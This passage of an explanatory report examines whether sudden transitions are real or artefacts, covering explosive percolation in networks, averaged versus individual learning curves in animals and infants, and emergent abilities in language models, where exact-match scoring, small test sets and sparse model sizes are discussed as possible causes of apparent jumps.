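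They found that S grows as a power of the distance past the threshold,

S ∝ (t − tc)^β,

where tc is the threshold, about 0.9232 for their rule, and β is about 0.0555. For an ordinary random network β is 1. Later simulations put it at 0.086 for the product rule itself. The table shows what the power alone contributes at various distances.

| Distance past threshold | β = 1 (ordinary network) | β = 0.086 (product rule) | β = 0.0555 (da Costa's rule) |
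|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| One millionth | 0.000001 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| One billionth | 0.000000001 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

The factor for da Costa's rule is already 0.46 at one millionth past the threshold. Halving it requires moving about 260,000 times closer to the threshold, compared with 3,100 times for the product rule and 256 times for the magnetisation of the two-dimensional Ising magnet.

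In a finite network, an observer cannot get arbitrarily close to the threshold, because each link changes t by 1/N. In a network of two billion nodes, the first link past the threshold moves t by half a billionth, and the power of that distance is already 0.3. Da Costa and colleagues give the example of a network with 10^18 nodes, where a single link still raises S from zero to about 0.1.

The exponent also explains how the window could be misleading. Suppose that S under the product rule equals (t − tc)^0.086 exactly. The largest cluster then passes half the network at 0.0003 links per node past the threshold, so the window can never be narrower than that, however large the network. At 60 million nodes the measured window was still roughly ten times as wide, so it could keep shrinking along a clean power law for several more factors of ten in N before it visibly levelled off.

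Da Costa and colleagues ran their rule on two billion nodes. On a graph of the whole process, S still seemed to jump. They fitted the data near the threshold with S₀ + b(t − tc)^β, where S₀ is the size of any true jump, and could conclude only that S₀ was below 0.05. They then wrote equations for the share of nodes in clusters of each size in an infinite network and solved the first million of them numerically. This lowered the upper limit on S₀ to 0.005, but a jump of 0.004 would still have fitted the results. They concluded that measurements of S could neither establish a discontinuity nor rule one out, even at this scale.

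### Cluster sizes and two-peaked histograms

Measuring S had not settled whether the transition was discontinuous, so researchers looked at other observables, including the distribution of cluster sizes at the threshold. If the number of clusters with s nodes falls as a power law, s^(−τ), clusters have no typical size. Physicists associate such power laws with continuous transitions. Several groups found one in explosive percolation, with τ slightly above 2, but still reported a discontinuity.

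They had some reason not to treat this as a contradiction. D'Souza describes the product rule as a "hybrid" transition, one that combines a break with power laws, and lists other systems that physicists had classified this way, including models of jammed granular materials. D'Souza and Nagler confirm that some jamming models combine a discontinuous order parameter with length scales that grow without limit. The power law was therefore a reason to doubt the claim, but refuting it required a further argument.

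The argument depends on whether τ is greater than 2. The share of the network in clusters of more than k nodes falls roughly as k^(2 − τ). If τ is above 2, this share goes to zero as k grows, so there is no large reserve of big clusters that could merge. In an ordinary random network τ is 5/2, and only about a thousandth of the nodes at the threshold belong to clusters of more than a million. For da Costa's rule τ is 2.0476, and about half do. The share falls to 1% only for clusters of more than 10^42 nodes. The reserve vanishes in the infinite limit, but in any network that could exist it contains a large part of the nodes.

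Da Costa and colleagues assumed the power law at the threshold and derived that S must grow continuously from zero, with τ = 2 + β/(1 + 3β). Their measured β gives τ = 2.0476, which matches the τ they measured separately. This is good evidence that the result holds for their own rule, but they extended it to the product rule only by arguing that the product rule suppresses large clusters less. Riordan and Warnke (2011), in *Achlioptas process phase transitions are continuous*, found the derivation interesting but far from a mathematical proof. They object that it assumes the transition is continuous and then shows that this assumption is self-consistent.

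Histograms of S seemed to support a discontinuous transition. To make such a histogram, researchers grow many separate networks, stop each at the threshold and count how often each value of S occurs. In a first-order transition such as melting, the histogram has two peaks, one for each phase, and the valley between them deepens as the system grows. Tian and Shi (2010), in *The Nature of Explosive Percolation Phase Transition*, found this pattern for the product rule in networks of 1,024 to 16,384 nodes, and at first took it as evidence of a first-order transition.

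In the revised version of their paper, they conclude that the transition is continuous, because both peaks drift towards zero. The right-hand peak moves so slowly that its drift is easy to miss. They estimate that its position falls as N^(−0.035), which is a drop of only 9% over the range of sizes they simulated.

Grassberger, Christensen and colleagues (2011), in *Explosive Percolation is Continuous, but with Unusual Finite Size Behavior*, repeated the exercise with networks of up to 67 million nodes, including more than 10,000 networks of the largest size. They explain that two peaks appear because each network acquires its giant cluster very quickly and at a slightly different value of t, so a snapshot rarely catches one half-grown. The peaks are therefore evidence that the change is sudden, but it is discontinuous only if the distance between them stays above zero as N grows. For the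 product rule, they found that the right-hand peak moves towards zero as N^(−0.04), so the network has to become about 30 million times larger for the peak's position to halve. The left-hand peak moves faster, so the gap widens in small networks before it eventually narrows, and extrapolating from small networks alone would wrongly suggest that it keeps widening.

They tested four rules and concluded that all four are continuous, each with its own exponent:

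- 0.086 for the product rule on a random network
- 0.040 for the product rule on a square lattice
- 0.214 for a rule whose two candidate links share a node
- 0.056 for da Costa's rule, in close agreement with the original estimate

### An upper bound and a proof

Lee, Kim and Park (2011), in *Continuity of the Explosive Percolation Transition*, simulated the product rule on networks of up to 2^37 nodes (about 137 billion). They estimated that it would take about 10^17 nodes to show directly from the size of the largest cluster that there is no jump. They instead used the state of the network just before the threshold, which they could measure more precisely.

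They considered the interval from the moment when the network contains the greatest number of different cluster sizes to just after the second-largest cluster reaches its peak size and merges with the largest. They then calculated how much the largest cluster could grow in that interval if every added link merged it with the next largest. Even in this extreme case, its gain as a share of the network shrinks as N^(−0.022). The true jump can be no larger, so it vanishes in the infinite limit. The bound shrinks only if τ is above 2, and they measured 2.06 with an uncertainty of 0.02. This is strong numerical evidence that the transition is continuous under the product rule, but it assumes that the measured exponent stays the same at sizes nobody has simulated.

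Riordan and Warnke removed that dependence. Their theorem covers every rule that draws a fixed number of random nodes at each step and must add a link if all of them lie in different clusters. The product rule and da Costa's rule both qualify. Under any such rule, the probability tends to zero as N grows that the largest cluster will go from a negligible share of the network to any fixed share in a number of steps negligible compared with N. The N^(2/3) window reported in 2009 therefore cannot hold for arbitrarily large N.

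The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that S jumped to some fixed share at the threshold. Each step merges only a few clusters, so the last steps could not assemble that share out of tiny clusters. For every k, a substantial share of the nodes must therefore already belong to clusters of at least k nodes when about N/k steps remain. Eric Friedman and Adam Landsberg had called such a stock of large clusters a "powder keg" and used it to argue that the transition was discontinuous.

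Riordan and Warnke show that random draws prevent a large share of the network from building up in medium-sized clusters before the threshold. In a network of N nodes, each step touches a given cluster of k nodes with a probability of about k/N, so a fair proportion of such clusters survive N/k steps untouched. If clusters of k to 2k nodes ever held a substantial share of the network, part of that share would therefore remain at the threshold. The same applies to clusters of 2k to 4k nodes, 4k to 8k and so on. Only a limited number of these size ranges can ever hold a substantial share, because the surviving parts cannot add up to more than the whole network.

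For large k, the keg would therefore have to consist mainly of clusters far larger than k, so there would be relatively few of them. Occasionally, all the nodes drawn in a step would come from these clusters, and the rule would have to merge two of them. These merges would soon produce a giant cluster, well before the N/k steps were over. The threshold would then have come earlier than it did, which is the contradiction.

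The theorem does not give the shape of the curve. For the product rule, Riordan and Warnke could not prove that S converges to a single curve as N grows. They proved only that if the share of nodes in clusters of each fixed size converges, then S does too, and its limit is continuous everywhere. The value of 0.086 still comes from simulation.

Real networks can still grow abruptly despite the theorem. D'Souza and Nagler report that the largest jump in S caused by a single link under the product rule shrinks as N^(−0.065), so a network must become about 43,000 times larger to halve the jump. In any network actually built by this rule, one link will therefore connect a large part of the network. The 2009 description is accurate for such networks, but extending it to infinite N was an error.

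### Rules that do produce a break

Some modified rules are genuinely discontinuous, and most of them avoid the forced mergers on which the proof depends. One way is to let the number of candidate links increase with the size of the network. The chance that all of them fall within the powder keg then goes to zero, so the rule can nearly always choose a link that does not. According to D'Souza and Nagler, Riordan and Warnke showed that the transition can be discontinuous if the number of candidates grows without limit, even as slowly as log(log N), where N is the number of nodes. For a billion nodes, log(log N) is about 3.0, and for a billion billion it is about 3.7. A simulation with three candidates at a single network size therefore cannot show whether its rule belongs to a family with a discontinuous transition or a continuous one.

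A model by Tom Bohman, Alan Frieze and Nicholas Wormald considers one candidate link at a time and may reject it to restrain the largest cluster, but it must accept at least a set fraction of candidates overall. The biggest jump in the largest cluster's share of the network from adding a single link stays the same however large the network becomes. When the set fraction is one half, two giant clusters appear at the same moment and remain separate.

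On a lattice, links join neighbours instead of random pairs of nodes, so the theorem does not apply. On a square lattice, three candidate links per step are enough to make the transition discontinuous if the rule avoids completing a path from one side to the other whenever possible. The first cluster to span the lattice then contains the entire system as soon as it forms.

The "devil's staircase" rule draws three nodes at a time and preferentially merges clusters of equal or similar size. The largest cluster never absorbs a smaller one, but smaller clusters merge with each other until one overtakes it. S rises continuously from zero at the threshold, as the theorem requires, but then makes infinitely many jumps, some arbitrarily close to the threshold. The jumps come at different values of t in each run, even in the infinite limit, so averaging over many runs blurs the sharp steps in each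 one.

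## Learning in animals and children: averaging hides steps and sparse sampling creates them

Averaging can hide sharp steps in animals and people as well as in networks. Data from a single rat or person are noisy, so researchers usually average many individuals into one learning curve, which plots performance (the observable) against the number of trials (the control variable). This curve is usually smooth, whether or not any individual learned smoothly.

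### Ten sudden learners and a smooth average

Suppose ten learners each score 0 before a certain trial and 1 from then on. Their scores change on trials 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10, 13, 18 and 28. An eleventh learner improves gradually, closing a tenth of the remaining gap to a perfect score on every trial, so its score after t trials is 1 − 0.9^t.

| Trial | Average of the ten sudden learners | The gradual learner |
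|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.34 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| 18 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| 28 | 1.0 | 0.95 |

The two columns stay close together, although none of the ten learners ever scores 0.5. If every learner who has not yet switched has a one-in-ten chance of switching on each trial, the expected share still at 0 after t trials is 0.9^t, so the expected average is 1 − 0.9^t. This is the gradual learner's formula, and adding learners only brings the average closer to it, so a larger group would not help to tell the columns apart. Averaging over training runs or test items can hide steps in neural networks in the same way.

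The confusion matters because the gradual formula is also a standard theory of conditioning, the process by which an animal learns that a signal predicts food or a shock. The theory says that each trial increases the strength of the association, V, by k(λ − V), where λ is the maximum strength and k is the learning rate. A smooth group average therefore appears to confirm the theory even if every animal learned in one step.

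Psychologists have long known that averaging can hide steps in learning. Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022), in *Slow or sudden*, trace the warnings to Krechevsky in the 1930s and Estes in the 1950s. Most researchers went on averaging, partly for good reasons. For example, a study of how a brain lesion affects learning has to compare groups, and averages make the comparison easier to reproduce.

### Change points in individual animals

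In 2004 Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam re-examined the individual records from several common experiments. The animals were pigeons pecking a key that signalled food, rabbits and rats blinking at a warning signal, rats entering a feeder, rats in a plus-shaped maze and mice in a water maze.

To find when an animal's behaviour changed, they used its running total of responses. A constant response rate makes this total rise in a straight line, and a change of rate bends the line. Their algorithm searches for bends and reports those that pass a significance threshold set by the user. They also fitted each record with a Weibull function,

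R = A(1 − e^(−(t/L)^s)),

where R is the response rate on trial t, A its final level, L sets how late the rise comes and s how abrupt it is. With s = 1 this is the gradual curve of the standard theory. If L is 100, responding then climbs from 10% to 90% of its final level between about trials 11 and 230. With s = 10 it makes the same climb between trials 80 and 109, and with a very large s the curve is practically a step.

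Most of the individual curves rose abruptly, often almost in a single step, from the untrained level to that of a well-trained animal. The three researchers found that the rise was at least as abrupt as the one in detection experiments, where a person goes from never noticing a faint stimulus to always noticing it as its strength increases. They suggested that an animal gathers evidence about whether the signal predicts food, and begins to respond fully once the evidence passes a decision threshold.

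### Rats that took a hundred trials

Harris (2011), in *The acquisition of conditioned responding*, tested this claim on 23 rats. Each rat heard a sound or saw a light for 30 seconds, 20 times a day for 18 days, and received a food pellet at the end of every presentation. Harris counted how often the rat put its head into the feeder during the signal and subtracted the count for the 30 seconds before it. He left out one rat that almost stopped responding after ten days.

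The group average followed the gradual curve almost perfectly, but this doesn't show how any single rat learned, so Harris fitted a Weibull function to each rat's data. On average, responding reached 10% of its final level on trial 24 and took another 129 trials, or more than six days, to reach 90%. The rise took 7 trials in the fastest rat and 357 in the slowest, so a few animals may have learned almost in a step, but most did not. In 2008, Kehoe and colleagues had reported a similarly continuous rise in the eyelid movements of individual rabbits.

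These figures depend somewhat on how Harris defined the observable. The rats visited the feeder less between signals as training went on. When he subtracted each rat's first-day baseline instead of its current one, the rise began on trial 36 and took 97 trials.

The delay before responding still looks awkward for the standard theory, in which learning is fastest on the first trial. Harris dealt with it by adding a response threshold, θ. The hidden strength V grows from the first trial, but the rat responds only to the extent that V exceeds the threshold:

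R = V − θ if V is above θ, and R = 0 otherwise.

This model fitted the rats' data about as well as the Weibull function did, accounting for 30.0% of the variation from trial to trial, compared with 30.3%. A third model, in which responding depends on several associations in series that each grow gradually, accounted for 30.4%.

A threshold cannot explain every delayed step, though. Once V passes θ, the response approaches its final level at the same rate k, so the rise from 10% to 90% always takes (ln 9)/k trials, wherever the threshold lies. The delay before the rise is −ln(1 − θ/λ)/k trials. It lasts as long as the rise only if the threshold is at 89% of the maximum strength, and ten times as long only if the threshold is within about one part in 3.5 billion of the maximum, which is hardly believable. A rat that ignored the signal for 200 trials and then reached full responding within 20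 would therefore be strong evidence against this model.

A modeller could still defend the theory by adding a ceiling, so that responding reaches its maximum when V is only just above the threshold. Gallistel and colleagues objected that a gradual theory with both a high threshold and a low ceiling can fit any step, so no learning curve could refute it. Harris used no ceiling. He needed a threshold above 60% of the maximum for nine of his rats, but the average for the rest was 22%.

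### Why the shape of behaviour does not settle the matter

Both accounts have an adjustable link between the animal's hidden state and its behaviour. In the chain rule, the hidden state is g and the link is f. If g changes gradually and the threshold is high, behaviour can show a late, fairly steep rise. A decision theory can also produce a gradual rise if the evidence or the decision threshold varies from trial to trial, so that the animal responds on only some trials. Harris accepts that such variation might explain his results, depending on the details of the theory.

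Noise makes the two even harder to separate. A rat's responding had a trial-to-trial standard deviation of about half its final level, and curves of rather different shapes can fit such scattered points equally well.

Comparing conditions, as well as curves, helps test these theories. In a second experiment, Harris trained 17 rats with two signals, one followed by food every time and the other only one time in three. According to a decision theory by Gallistel and Gibbon, a rat needs the same number of rewarded trials to start responding to either signal, so it should need three times as many trials in total for the second. The rats took 21 trials for the first and 47 for the second, a little over twice as many. This counts against their theory, though a different decision rule might predict the right ratio. The gradual theory did better here. It correctly predicted a lower final response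 to the less reliable signal, and it could fit each rat's responses to both signals with a single threshold.

Another way to separate g from f is to measure the same animal in two ways. Moore and Kuchibhotla describe an experiment in which mice learned to lick for water at one tone and not to lick at another. The experimenters mixed in a few probe trials without water. Early in training, the mice distinguished the tones better on these trials than on the rewarded ones. Performance on the probe trials improved quickly and similarly in every mouse, while performance on rewarded trials improved slowly and varied between mice.

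Moore and Kuchibhotla conclude that the mice learned the rule fast, probably within a few dozen trials, and took much longer to act on it reliably when water was available. They think thirst or exploration may have interfered. In Harris's model, by contrast, the hidden learning is gradual and a threshold delays its effect on behaviour. The probe trials also measure knowledge only indirectly, because they still rely on licking, which the mice had learned to do for a reward.

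A finer score from the same task also detected learning earlier. Before the mice stopped licking at the wrong tone, they began to hesitate, but a record of "licked" or "did not lick" missed this. Studies of infants have had a similar problem. Babies do not usually reach for a hidden object until about eight months, and Jean Piaget inferred that younger ones do not know it still exists. Later researchers lifted the cover to show that the object had vanished, and found that five-month-olds looked longer, as they do at surprising events.

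### Hebb's repeated list

In 1961 Donald Hebb asked people to recall lists of nine digits immediately after each presentation. Without telling them, he repeated one list several times among the new ones. On average, recall of the repeated list improved steadily, and later experiments with letters, faces and positions found the same pattern. Psychologists commonly assumed that every repetition strengthens the memory a little, adding a few percentage points to recall.

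Musfeld and Oberauer (2026), in *Revisiting Hebb*, argue that this conclusion rests on averaging. They simulated one group whose members learn gradually at different rates, and another whose members each learn the whole list in a single repetition, but at different times. The two groups' average learning curves are almost identical.

They then applied a model from their earlier work to two real data sets of about 300 people each. The model estimates when each person begins to improve and how fast, as well as what share of the group improves at all. One task used arrays of six coloured squares, with one array appearing 30 times. The other used lists of nine consonants, with one list repeated 20 times. In both, the group average climbed gradually, but the estimated individual curve began to rise only after a delay and was then steeper than the average. The tasks differed mainly in how many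 people learned and how soon they started, and learning then went at a similar pace in both.

People who never learn the repeated list also flatten the average. If half a group stays at 40% correct and the other half goes from 40% to 100%, the group average rises half as fast as the learners' average and never exceeds 70%.

The results are good evidence against steady improvement from the first repetition, but weaker evidence for learning in a single step. The model allows anything from a slow climb to a steep one, and the curve that Musfeld and Oberauer report combines the average starting point with the average rate, so it may not match any individual's learning exactly.

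### Infant skills recorded every day

Sparse sampling can cause the opposite error, even in the record of a single learner. In *What Is the Shape of Developmental Change?*, Adolph, Robinson and colleagues (2008) studied 32 motor skills, from sitting and crawling to standing and walking, in 11 infants. Parents used written criteria to record on a daily checklist whether they had seen their child perform each skill. Standing, for example, counted only if the child balanced for at least three seconds without holding on to anything.

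The checklists gave 261 usable records, each covering one skill in one infant. Only 41 showed a single abrupt change from absent to present. In the other 220, the skill switched between absent and present 3 to 72 times. One infant switched between standing and not standing 21 times over several weeks.

Adolph and colleagues then simulated less frequent visits. They kept every second day of each record, then every third, and so on up to every 31st, using every possible starting day, and assumed that nothing had changed between visits. The table gives the results for three intervals.

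| Interval | Average number of changes per record | Fluctuating records that looked like a single step | Average error in onset age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 11.7 | none | 4.3 days |
| Weekly | 2.5 | 51% | 6.3 days |
| Monthly | 1.2 | 91% | 15.1 days |

With monthly visits, 93% of all records looked like single steps, compared with 16% in the daily data. The ability to detect fluctuations fell rapidly once the gap between observations exceeded two or three days, and beyond a week most records had lost more than three quarters of their changes.

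Suppose an infant never shows a skill at first, then has an independent 50% chance of showing it each day for three weeks, and then shows it every day. A monthly visitor sees the infant at most once during those three weeks, so the record contains a single change whatever happens that day. A weekly visitor sees the infant three times, which gives eight equally likely sequences. In four of them the skill never disappears after its first appearance, so half of all such infants will seem to have acquired it in one step. With daily visits, the chance of seeing a single step is about 1 in 95,000.

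Estimating an onset age is harder when a skill comes and goes. Adolph and colleagues used a running score that keeps four fifths of its value from one day to the next and gains 1 on each day the infant performs the skill. The skill counts as established when the score passes 75% of its upper limit of 5, which takes seven consecutive days of performing the skill if the score starts at zero. The researchers then trace the score back to its last low point to date the onset.

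They also created more variants of each record by shuffling the days within each two-week block, so even daily sampling has an average error of 4.3 days. Going from daily to weekly visits adds only two days to that error, but it makes half of the fluctuating records look like steps. Weekly visits may therefore be adequate for estimating when a skill appears, but not for describing how it develops. With visits every 30 days, more than a third of the estimates were wrong by over two weeks, and the largest error in the study was 109 days. Most of the monthly estimates were too late, because a visitor cannot record a new skill until the next visit.

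The fluctuations seem unlikely to be mistakes by the parents. Eight of the infants had a parent who was a professor or doctoral student in psychology or anthropology, so these parents were unusually careful observers. In a separate study with 95 less specialised parents, similar diaries agreed with researchers' home visits on 11 of 12 measures. Parents who had seen a child stand once might also tend to tick the box again the next day, which would hide fluctuations rather than add them.

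Adolph and colleagues think that the infants were performing near the limit of their ability. A child who can usually balance for about three seconds will pass a three-second criterion on some days and fail it on others. On this reading, the underlying ability improves gradually, but scoring it as pass or fail produces a fluctuating record, and infrequent visits miss the fluctuations and show a single step.

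Although sparse sampling tends to create steps in yes-or-no records, it tends to hide them in graded measurements such as height. When Lampl and colleagues measured infants every day, they found that a baby could grow by as much as 1.65 centimetres in one day and then not at all for days or weeks. Quarterly or yearly measurements miss these pauses and produce the smooth curves on standard growth charts.

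### Individual records, aligned curves and denser sampling

The most direct remedy for averaging is to examine each learner separately, but real steps can be identified only with a very large number of observations. Smooth curves often explain apparent steps just as well or better, according to *Power Steps to Perfection*, a Psychonomic Society article on a study of practice with 25,000 data points.

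Averaging within an individual record can also hide a sudden switch. If an animal's performance switches from 0 to 1 halfway through a session, the averages for the sessions before, during and after the switch are 0, 0.5 and 1. Researchers often average over a moving window instead, such as the last 20 trials, which turns a sudden switch in the share of correct responses into a ramp 20 trials long. Deliano, Tabelow and colleagues (2016), in *Improving Accuracy and Temporal Resolution of Learning Curve Estimation*, show that averaging over such windows causes systematic errors because it assumes constant performance within each window, and propose methods that estimate performance trial by trial.

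Software distributed by MIT produces a learning curve with 95% confidence bounds. It defines the "learning trial" as the first trial at which there is 95% certainty that the subject will perform better than chance for the rest of the experiment. This trial therefore depends on the amount of evidence as well as on the learner. If two subjects learned at the same moment, the one who responded more erratically would usually get a later learning trial.

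Another remedy is to align the learners on the trial at which each of them changed, and then average. Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, use this method to study people discovering a rule for sorting images into two categories. They divide the session into blocks of six trials and define block 0 as the start of a long run with at least five correct answers per block. Nearly all of the improvement came between two successive blocks. In one experiment, accuracy averaged 56% before the run began and 97% after, and in another it went from 55% to 96%.

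Alignment can also create a false jump, because block 0 is defined so that the block before it was worse. Consider someone whose true accuracy is 75% throughout and who happens to have a good run. The block just before the run must contain at most four correct answers, and such blocks average 59%. The first block of the run must contain at least five, and such blocks average 89%. The aligned curve will therefore jump by 30 percentage points even though the person learned nothing.

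Smith and Ell checked for this by simulating learners with 676 combinations of true accuracy before and after the change, repeating each simulation 10,000 times. Only simulated learners whose true accuracy was almost the same as the observed averages, about 55% before the change and 96% after, produced those averages. The jump in rule learning is therefore real when measured in blocks of six trials, but such blocks cannot show whether it happens within a single trial.

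A similar check showed that an apparent jump in the learning of Harris's rats could be a product of the analysis. When he aligned their records on the change points found by Gallistel's algorithm, average responding rose sharply from one trial to the next, as Morris and Bouton had found in a similar experiment in 2006. He then generated artificial records from the smooth curves he had fitted to the rats, adding random variation of the same size as theirs, and the same analysis produced a very similar jump. The algorithm tends to put change points where a low count happens to precede a high one, and alignment puts all these accidents on the same trial. An aligned jump is evidence of sudden learning only if it is larger than the jump that smooth learners with equally noisy behaviour would produce.

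Sparse sampling has a more obvious remedy, observing more often, but there is no general rule for how often. For sound waves, engineers can rely on a theorem that requires sampling at more than twice the highest frequency present. But development is rarely periodic, and researchers do not know in advance how quickly the important changes happen. To choose a suitable interval, they need to know the shape of the curve, which they can discover only by sampling at a suitable interval. The limit of about a week that Adolph and colleagues found applies to infant motor skills, and may be too long or needlessly short for other abilities.

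Frequent observation also takes a lot of effort. One family in the infant study gave up after three months because the parents found the daily diary too gruelling. Repeated testing can change the behaviour under study, and very dense records can hide slow patterns under short-term variation, just as a second-by-second plot of activity makes a 24-hour rhythm hard to see. A researcher who can sample a few learners densely can thin those records afterwards, as Adolph and colleagues did, and find the interval at which the shape of the curve begins to change before choosing a schedule for the rest.

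## Emergent abilities in language models and the argument that the metric creates them

The researchers who first reported sudden abilities in language models could test only a few sizes of each model, because large models are expensive to train. Google's PaLM came in three sizes. OpenAI's GPT-3 came in eight, but none had between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network).

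### The claim of 2022

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected results that earlier papers had reported for several families of models. They defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. On a graph, scores stay close to random guessing up to a certain scale and then rise well above chance, a pattern they compared to a phase transition. They mostly measured scale by training compute, counted in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations). Graphs against the number of parameters looked similar, because developers had increased compute and parameters together.

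Most of the tests used few-shot prompting, in which the tester gives the model a few solved examples followed by a new question and lets it continue the text. The model gets no further training, so any ability it shows comes from having learned to predict text.

Many of the results came from BIG-bench, a suite of more than 200 tasks. One task is to add and subtract three-digit numbers and multiply two-digit numbers. GPT-3's score on it stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then began to rise at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA showed the same pattern, with its score starting to rise at 68 billion parameters.

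Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, give two examples. On three-digit addition, GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters were right less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion-parameter model scored 8% and the 175-billion-parameter model scored 80%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects on which guessing gives 25%, DeepMind's Gopher models scored under 30% below 6 billion parameters and 60% at 280 billion. Over the same range of sizes, the models' average prediction loss on ordinary text fell smoothly. Ganguli and colleagues compare this contrast to weather forecasting, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average.

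Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* lists 67 BIG-bench tasks and 51 MMLU subjects as emergent. Such claims depend heavily on which model sizes were available. For 44 of the 51 subjects, the ability first appears in the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla, and the next smaller version has 7 billion parameters. Scores in those subjects may have jumped somewhere between the two sizes or climbed steadily.

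Extrapolation failed in at least one well-documented case. In the Word in Context test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did little better than chance even at its largest size. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, suggested that the cause might be the model's architecture, which processes text in only one direction. PaLM, which has the same limitation, later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters.

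The size at which an ability appears also varies between model families. Wei and colleagues count 14 BIG-bench tasks on which the largest LaMDA and GPT-3 models scored near chance but a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better, even though it was less than half the size of either and used less training compute. They suggest better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons.

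The paper was widely taken up, and *Emergence* puts its citations at more than 5,500 after four years.

### Loss and partial credit in the original paper

Wei and colleagues had already considered whether the metric was responsible. They noted that exact match, which gives credit only if the whole answer is right, can make small improvements look like a sudden ability. To check, they measured LaMDA's loss on the correct answers in six BIG-bench tasks where its scores had risen abruptly. This loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, so it falls as p rises, even while every answer is still wrong.

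On all six tasks, the loss fell with model size even among small models whose scores had not yet risen, so these models were improving in some respect. But on the three tasks with written answers, the loss also began to fall faster at about the size at which the score rose sharply. Wei and colleagues also scored three written tasks with every metric that BIG-bench provided, including some that give partial credit, and the scores still rose abruptly. They concluded that all-or-nothing scoring was at best an incomplete explanation.

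On the three multiple-choice tasks, the loss fell on the wrong options as well as the right one as models grew, because small models tended to give extreme probabilities and larger ones more moderate ones. On a question with two options, a model that picks one at random and gives it 99% has an average loss of 2.3, while a model that gives each option 50% has a loss of 0.69, even though it is no better at identifying the right answer. A smooth fall in loss can therefore reflect less overconfidence rather than growing ability. On these tasks, the losses for the right and wrong options separated only at larger model sizes, where accuracy also rose.

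### From single tokens to whole answers

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo gave the metric a much larger role in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Their argument starts from the token, the unit in which a model writes, which may be a word, part of a word or a digit. Suppose that the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, for example as a power law,

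loss = (N/c)^α,

where c is a constant and α is negative. Since the loss is −ln p, the probability of getting one token right is

p = e^(−loss),

which rises smoothly towards 1. If an answer has L tokens, exact match requires all of them to be right. If each token is right or wrong independently of the others, the probability of this is p multiplied by itself L times:

exact match = p^L.

Schaeffer and colleagues compare this with token edit distance, the number of tokens you would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. If we ignore additions and deletions, the average distance is L(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. The table shows both measures for an answer of 10 tokens.

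| Chance that a token is right | Exact match | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Raising token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three of the five errors in a typical answer but adds only 11 percentage points to exact match. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.99 removes fewer than two errors and adds about 80 points. In the chain rule from the start of the report, p is the state g, and the scoring rule contributes the factor f′ = 10p⁹, so an extra percentage point of token accuracy adds about 0.02 points of exact match at p = 0.5 and about 9 points at p = 0.99.

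Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not independent. When a model adds numbers, for instance, one missed carry can make several digits wrong. If all ten tokens were always right or wrong together, exact-match accuracy would equal the per-token accuracy p, and the scoring rule would not steepen the curve. Real answers fall between this extreme and full independence, so p^L overstates the steepening when errors cluster.

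### Tests too small to register success

The second mechanism is the size of the test, since a test with n items cannot give a score between zero and 1/n. With p = 0.5 and L = 10, a model gets on average one answer in 1,024 completely right. On a 100-item test, it has a 91% chance of scoring zero, which is also the score of a model that can never succeed. The test would need about 3,070 items for the model to have a 95% chance of getting at least one answer right.

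Exact match makes this problem worse because it produces such low scores. Edit distance draws on every token, so 100 answers of 10 tokens each supply 1,000 observations. This makes it easy to tell a model that gets half its tokens right from one that gets none. Some benchmarks were also very small. One of the six tasks that Wei and colleagues analysed had only 32 items, so the score of a model with a true accuracy of 50% would typically be off by about 9 percentage points.

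The third factor Schaeffer and colleagues give is that researchers had tested too few large models. If one model is on the flat part of the curve and the next is near the top, the graph has no points on the slope between them.

### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the argument on GPT-3, because anyone could query it. OpenAI offered four versions at the time, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They tested each version on multiplying pairs of two-digit numbers and adding pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt.

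With exact-match scoring, the familiar jump appeared for answers of four or five digits. The researchers then scored the same outputs by edit distance and reported that performance improved smoothly with model size. Edit distance also grew roughly in proportion to answer length, as L(1 − p) predicts.

They then used exact match again, but generated more test questions. All four models, including the smallest, now scored above chance on both tasks. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

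Rescoring is a fair way to test whether a jump comes from the model or the metric. If a model had acquired addition all at once, most of its digits would have become correct together, and edit distance would also have changed suddenly. Results on the larger test sets also contradict the part of the 2022 definition that says the ability is absent in smaller models, since those models showed it weakly.

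The evidence for smoothness is weaker. The tests covered four models, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so the results cannot show how performance changes between those two sizes. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) object that the rescored curves are irregular at several answer lengths, and that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the results from the larger test sets on a logarithmic vertical axis, which can make a jump look smooth. For the longer answers, accuracy still climbs from under 10% to nearly 100% between the smaller models and the largest. They add that Schaeffer and colleagues compared these results with their formula only by eye, without error bounds or statistical tests.

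These objections weaken the claim that the jump disappears, but not the finding that small models sometimes succeed. A logarithmic axis is a reasonable way to show the difference between 0.1% and 1%, which an ordinary axis would hide. But it also gives the rise from 10% to 100% the same height as the rise from 0.1% to 1%, and someone who wants correct sums cares about the larger rise.

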